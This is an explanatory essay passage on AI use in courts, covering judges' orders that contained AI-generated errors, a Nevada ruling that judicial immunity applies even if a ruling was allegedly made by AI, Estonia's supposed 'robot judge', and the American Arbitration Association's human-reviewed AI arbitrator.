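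A judge's name on an order does not guarantee that its contents were properly checked. In 2025, federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate both issued orders containing errors from generative AI. In Wingate's case, the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reports, a clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help write a draft, which the court published before anyone had checked it. Neals's chambers had a policy against using generative AI for legal research or drafting, but an intern used it anyway. In both cases AI was only assisting, and the errors got through because checking failed, so a rule that AI may only assist would not have prevented them.

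### The Nevada ruling on judicial immunity

A federal court in Nevada recently considered an allegation that a judge had left a ruling entirely to AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself in his divorce, had filed five motions with Judge Mari Parlade, who denied them all in a single order. Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that the motions were supposed to include the phrase "memorandum of points and authorities" in capital letters. Phillips had included it, but not in capitals, and he took the judge's failure to notice it as proof that AI had reviewed the motions and that she hadn't checked the result.

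Phillips sued Parlade. US judges normally have absolute immunity from lawsuits over their rulings, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. The exceptions are non-judicial acts and acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied because Parlade had delegated all of her decision-making and hadn't used any human thought.

Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case in August 2026. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, quotes the four factors she used to determine whether an act is judicial:

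1. whether it is a normal judicial function;
2. whether the events took place in the judge's chambers;
3. whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge;
4. whether the events arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity.

Navarro found that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function, that the dispute was about Phillips's pending case, and that Phillips hadn't alleged that anything happened outside chambers. It was enough for immunity that Parlade was a judge ruling in a case before her, whether or not she had thought about the motions.

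Immunity doesn't mean that judges may leave their rulings to AI. It also protects malicious rulings, which judges are still not allowed to make. Its purpose is to make people who lose a case appeal instead of suing the judge. Navarro didn't decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether doing so would have been lawful, and Berman points out that nothing in the decision supports the claim that she used it.

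An appeal court might treat a fully delegated ruling as invalid, but someone would first have to show that the judge had delegated it. Phillips's evidence was weak, because a hurried clerk or an ordinary text search could also have missed a phrase that wasn't in capitals. Most litigants would have no better evidence, since they see the order but not how the judge produced it. If the law is to require real judgement, courts will probably have to record what the program supplied and what the judge changed.

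### Estonia's "robot judge" and the AI arbitrator

Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it had never had a project to develop a "robot judge", although articles about AI often describe Estonia as the country that replaced judges in small cases. *Wired* had reported in 2019 that the ministry wanted such a system for disputes over less than €7,000. The ministry was interested in automating procedural steps, including parts of the payment order procedure, which courts use to collect uncontested debts. These cases call for much less judgement than disputed claims, because the debtor can object and bring the matter before a judge.

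The American Arbitration Association has gone further with its AI arbitrator, launched in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties agree to resolve on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims for the parties to confirm, then analyses the evidence and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final award.

A human is therefore in the loop, and the parties, unlike criminal defendants, have chosen the procedure. Asking the parties to confirm the summary is a useful check, because they are more likely than a busy arbitrator to notice a missing document. But the arbitrator sees a complete draft before deciding, which creates the risk of anchoring described earlier. The association could test how much the review contributes by giving some of the same files to arbitrators who haven't seen the draft and comparing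 their awards with the reviewers' awards.
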